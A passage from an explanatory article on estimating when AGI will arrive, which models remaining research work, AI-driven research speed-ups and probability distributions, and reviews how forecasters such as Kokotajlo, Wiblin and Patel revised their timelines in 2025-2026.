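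The length of the wait depends most on how much work remains. Increasing the remaining work from 5 years to 100 makes the wait 20 times as long in the first two rows, 14 times in the third and nearly 5 times in the last. If only 5 years of work remain, the four answers are within nine months of each other, so there is little point in debating the speed-up. The answers range from 8 years to 50 if 100 years of work remain, and whether the speed-up keeps rising then matters a great deal. The 8-year answer requires a final speed-up of nearly 37 times, which anyone who gives that answer should be ready to defend.

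If the speed-up keeps growing, its current size matters less, though that is what people try hardest to measure. With thirty years of work left and a speed-up that doubles every two years, starting at 3 instead of 2 shortens the wait from 5.3 years to 4.3. Starting at 2 but doubling every four years lengthens it to 7.4.

These figures leave out growth in the number of researchers and chips, which raises the pace separately. For example, the earlier estimate for a growing field without AI was 14 to 20 years. A constant speed-up of 1.3, near the middle of today's range for conceptual work, would shorten that to 11 to 16 years.

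### From one number to a distribution

A single date is misleading because nobody knows the remaining work to within a factor of ten. It is better to list the possibilities for what is missing and estimate the remaining work and the speed-up for each.

Suppose three cases are equally likely. In the first, known methods are enough, the median remaining work is 5 years, and AI speeds it up by a factor of 2 at first, rising to 4 after two years and staying there. In the second, one idea is missing that would take a median of 15 years to find, and AI speeds up the search by a factor of only 1.3. In the third, three such ideas must be found one after another, with the same speed-up. These numbers are invented, but they roughly match the views and measurements described so far.

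We use Lindy's law to set the spread within each case. With a median of *a* years, the chance that *w* years of work are enough is *w* ÷ (*a* + *w*). If AGI needs three ideas in turn, we cube that chance. In the first case, the median is 5 years and the field completes 5.8 + 8 = 13.8 years of work by the end of 2030, so the chance of AGI by then is 13.8 ÷ (5 + 13.8), or 73%.

| Case | AGI by end of 2030 | By end of 2036 | By end of 2050 |
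|---|---|---|---|
| Known methods are enough | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| One idea is missing | 26% | 46% | 68% |
| Three ideas are missing, in turn | 2% | 10% | 31% |
| All three cases together | 34% | 48% | 64% |

The median date for AGI is around the end of 2037, but there is a 10% chance that it arrives after 2160. The formula gives a 13% chance that AGI arrives within a year, and someone who thinks no system is close to AGI should lower that figure.

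The chance by 2030 depends mainly on how likely the first case is. If we lower its weight from a third to a tenth and split the rest evenly, the chance falls from 34% to 20%. If we raise the weight to two-thirds, the chance rises to 53%.

Forecasters who share a model can still disagree widely about how late a milestone might arrive. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each gave a distribution for the arrival of the Automated Coder. Their medians were January 2030, November 2027 and January 2029, a range of a little over two years. They were 90% confident it would arrive by October 2070, April 2030 and January 2050, respectively.

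### Common errors

Forecasters can easily count AI's help twice. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues extended the recent rate of AI progress in a straight line and got a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, about 14 months later. That rate already includes AI's speed-up of 1.7, so it would be a mistake to divide the 14 months by 1.7 and get about eight months.

Another error is to apply the speed-up of coding to all research. If coding is half of the work and becomes ten times as fast, thirty years of work still takes 16.5 years by Amdahl's law, not the three years you get by dividing the whole thirty by ten.

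People also mix forecasts that have different endpoints. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that a "timeline" can measure, from the development of a system with certain abilities to the death of every human. Forecasts can also have different conditions. Several of the shortest assume that neither companies nor governments deliberately slow AI down, so they are not forecasts of what will happen.

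Even with clear endpoints, adding the median lengths of successive stages doesn't generally give the median for the total. In August 2026 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats all humans on the job around 2033. Yet he thought the second would probably follow within a year of the first.

An example shows how this can be consistent. Suppose full automation is equally likely to come in 2028, 2031 or 2040, and that AI better than all humans follows after one year with a 60% chance and after ten years with a 40% chance. The median date for full automation is 2031 and the median gap is one year, but the median date for AI better than all humans is 2038, because the 40% chance of a ten-year gap pushes it back.

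A less obvious error is to use the same speed-up regardless of which idea is missing. AI would help least in the cases where the most work remains, and the best measurements of the speed-up are for work on known methods. If we apply the first case's speed-up to all three cases in the example, the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 rises from 34% to 44%, and the median date moves from the end of 2037 to the start of 2032.

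### What published forecasts assume

Patel expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. After that, he expects each year to bring about six years of progress at the recent pace. If the speed-up were 2 for the next two years and 6 for the two after that, the field would complete 16 years of work by the end of 2030. So his forecast of AI that matches the best experts in every field by 2030 can be right only if no more than about 16 years of work remain or the speed-up rises well beyond 6.

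Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He has since changed his mind, mainly about how much AI can speed up research despite its limitations. In his answers to objections, he still says that AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that its lack of basic learning abilities makes it less productive. In our formula, he raised *s* and *g* much more than he lowered *D*.

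Christiano gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. He expects the automation of AI development to bring "rapid increases in the quality and quantity of labor" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). If research starts at twice its normal speed, the speed-up would have to double about every five months to complete five years of work within one calendar year, and every two months to complete thirty. The forecast is therefore much easier to defend if little work remains.

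Very roughly, 80,000 Hours puts 40% on AI having transformative effects within the next few years, 30% on a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30% on everything else. It adds that these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. In the fast case, recent trends continue and recursive self-improvement works at least a bit. In the slower case, growth in compute and the workforce slows before AI can replace the missing effort. In most of the remaining 30%, AI becomes excellent at clearly defined tasks but stays poor at long, ill-defined ones. This resembles the second row of the first table, where AI can't speed up a third of the work.

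Byrnes guesses that the next paradigm is 5 to 25 years away, and Benson-Tilsen gives a median of about 2075. Both assume that AI helps little with the ideas still missing. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mostly about how large the speed-up from AI will become.

Several methods can also agree because they share an assumption. In November Lifland and colleagues used half a dozen methods to predict when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive, and most of their answers fell between February 2027 and mid-2028. Three of the methods extrapolated, respectively, a measure of AI's research taste, Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does, and employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them. All the methods start from how AI has improved or helped so far, so their agreement is only weak evidence that no big idea is missing.

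### How forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

Many forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier in 2026. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, recalls that in October 2025 reasoning models seemed to generalise less than people had hoped and agents were too unreliable to use. Many people in the industry thought AI needed continual learning or another major change before it could do significant jobs. Two months later, programmers found they could leave Claude Opus 4.5 to do large projects alone. As far as Wiblin could tell, more scaling and reinforcement learning had been enough, without progress on any of the supposed obstacles.

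| Forecaster | Milestone | Earlier forecast | Later forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 (around the start of 2026) | November 2027 (August 2026) |
| Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 (August 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) |
| Wiblin | Full automation of AI research becomes plausible | 2029–2030 (January 2026) | 2028 (July 2026) |
| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | At least the better part of a decade away (early 2026) | By 2030 (November 2026) |

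Company leaders revised their forecasts less, because they already expected AGI soon. For example, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2025 that AGI was probably three to five years away, and in June 2026 that it was "only a few years out".

Kokotajlo first revised his estimate because of progress in coding. In April the AI Futures Project reported that the length of software tasks AI can complete was doubling about every 4 months, rather than every 5.5 as he had thought. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he lowered his estimate of how long a task an Automated Coder would need to handle reliably, from three years to one.

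The project has also compared events with *AI 2027*, its scenario in which AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was going at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and by August the project's estimate was 70–90%. In November the project calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress by as much as it does five months later in the scenario. That is a different measure, so AI as a whole is not necessarily ahead of the scenario.

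METR's assessment moved forecasts more than any other observation. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the project's model, the most aggressive of the three, implied less than a 4% chance that AI would produce a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

The assessment may not have deserved so much weight. Anthropic had given a similar estimate in August, so people who trusted the company had little to learn from the new assessment. In his post on the revised forecasts, Mowshowitz thinks many people were making a change they should have made months earlier, and worries that some are now overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

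AI has progressed faster in mathematics than nearly everyone expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

He attributes his early misses to two mistakes. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected benchmark scores to rise by steady amounts, but a rise from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. Both mistakes are about extrapolating progress from known methods, so correcting them doesn't help estimate how long a new idea will take.

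In July Wiblin listed five reasons to expect AGI sooner and one to expect it later, because AI remained bad at messy real-world work. For example, the company Andon Labs had put AI in charge of a café in Stockholm. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. After two months, the café had $2,000 left of its original $18,000. Overall, Wiblin shortened his forecast by only about a year.

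### Observations that should change an estimate

The best time to decide what would change an estimate is before it happens. The table suggests some observations for each input.

| Input | Reason to expect AGI sooner | Reason to expect AGI later |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ideas | A model with fixed weights masters an unfamiliar subject using its own notes, or a business run by AI makes a steady profit | Two more generations of models hardly improve at long projects without checkable results, despite direct training |
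| Research effort | Compute keeps tripling each year after 2028, or a leading company gives a tenth of its chips to alternatives to LLMs | Investment falls, or compute grows by only 50% a year |
| Speed-up for known methods | Outsiders measure a doubling of pace at a second company | Capability indexes return to their old slope although companies use more agents |
| Speed-up for conceptual work | Agents find a new learning method that rival companies adopt | Agents with plenty of compute find only small improvements for several more years |
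| Growth of the speed-up | Progress keeps accelerating at a company whose chips and staff have stopped growing | A company automates nearly all its research and its progress only doubles |

Wiblin did some of this in July. He attributed the jump in Anthropic's scores with Mythos Preview to the one-off effect of training a much larger model, because its successor, released two months later, seemed to return to the old rate of progress. He said that another acceleration in Anthropic's next release would be "a big deal". METR's autumn data show a steeper slope even after allowing for the jump, so anyone who shared Wiblin's view in July should have raised their estimate of the speed-up for known methods.

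How far the final date should move depends on which input the observation affects. In the example with three cases, suppose a new measurement raises the speed-up in the first case by half, so that it starts at 3 and stops rising at 6. The chance of AGI by the end of 2030 rises only from 34% to 36%. Suppose instead that an observation is twice as likely if known methods are enough as if they are not. It would raise the first case's weight from a third to a half, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 to 44%.

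Several reports of the same thing should count only once. Anthropic's code counts, its polls of employees and METR's assessment all describe one company in one year, so treating them as three independent observations would move the estimate too far.
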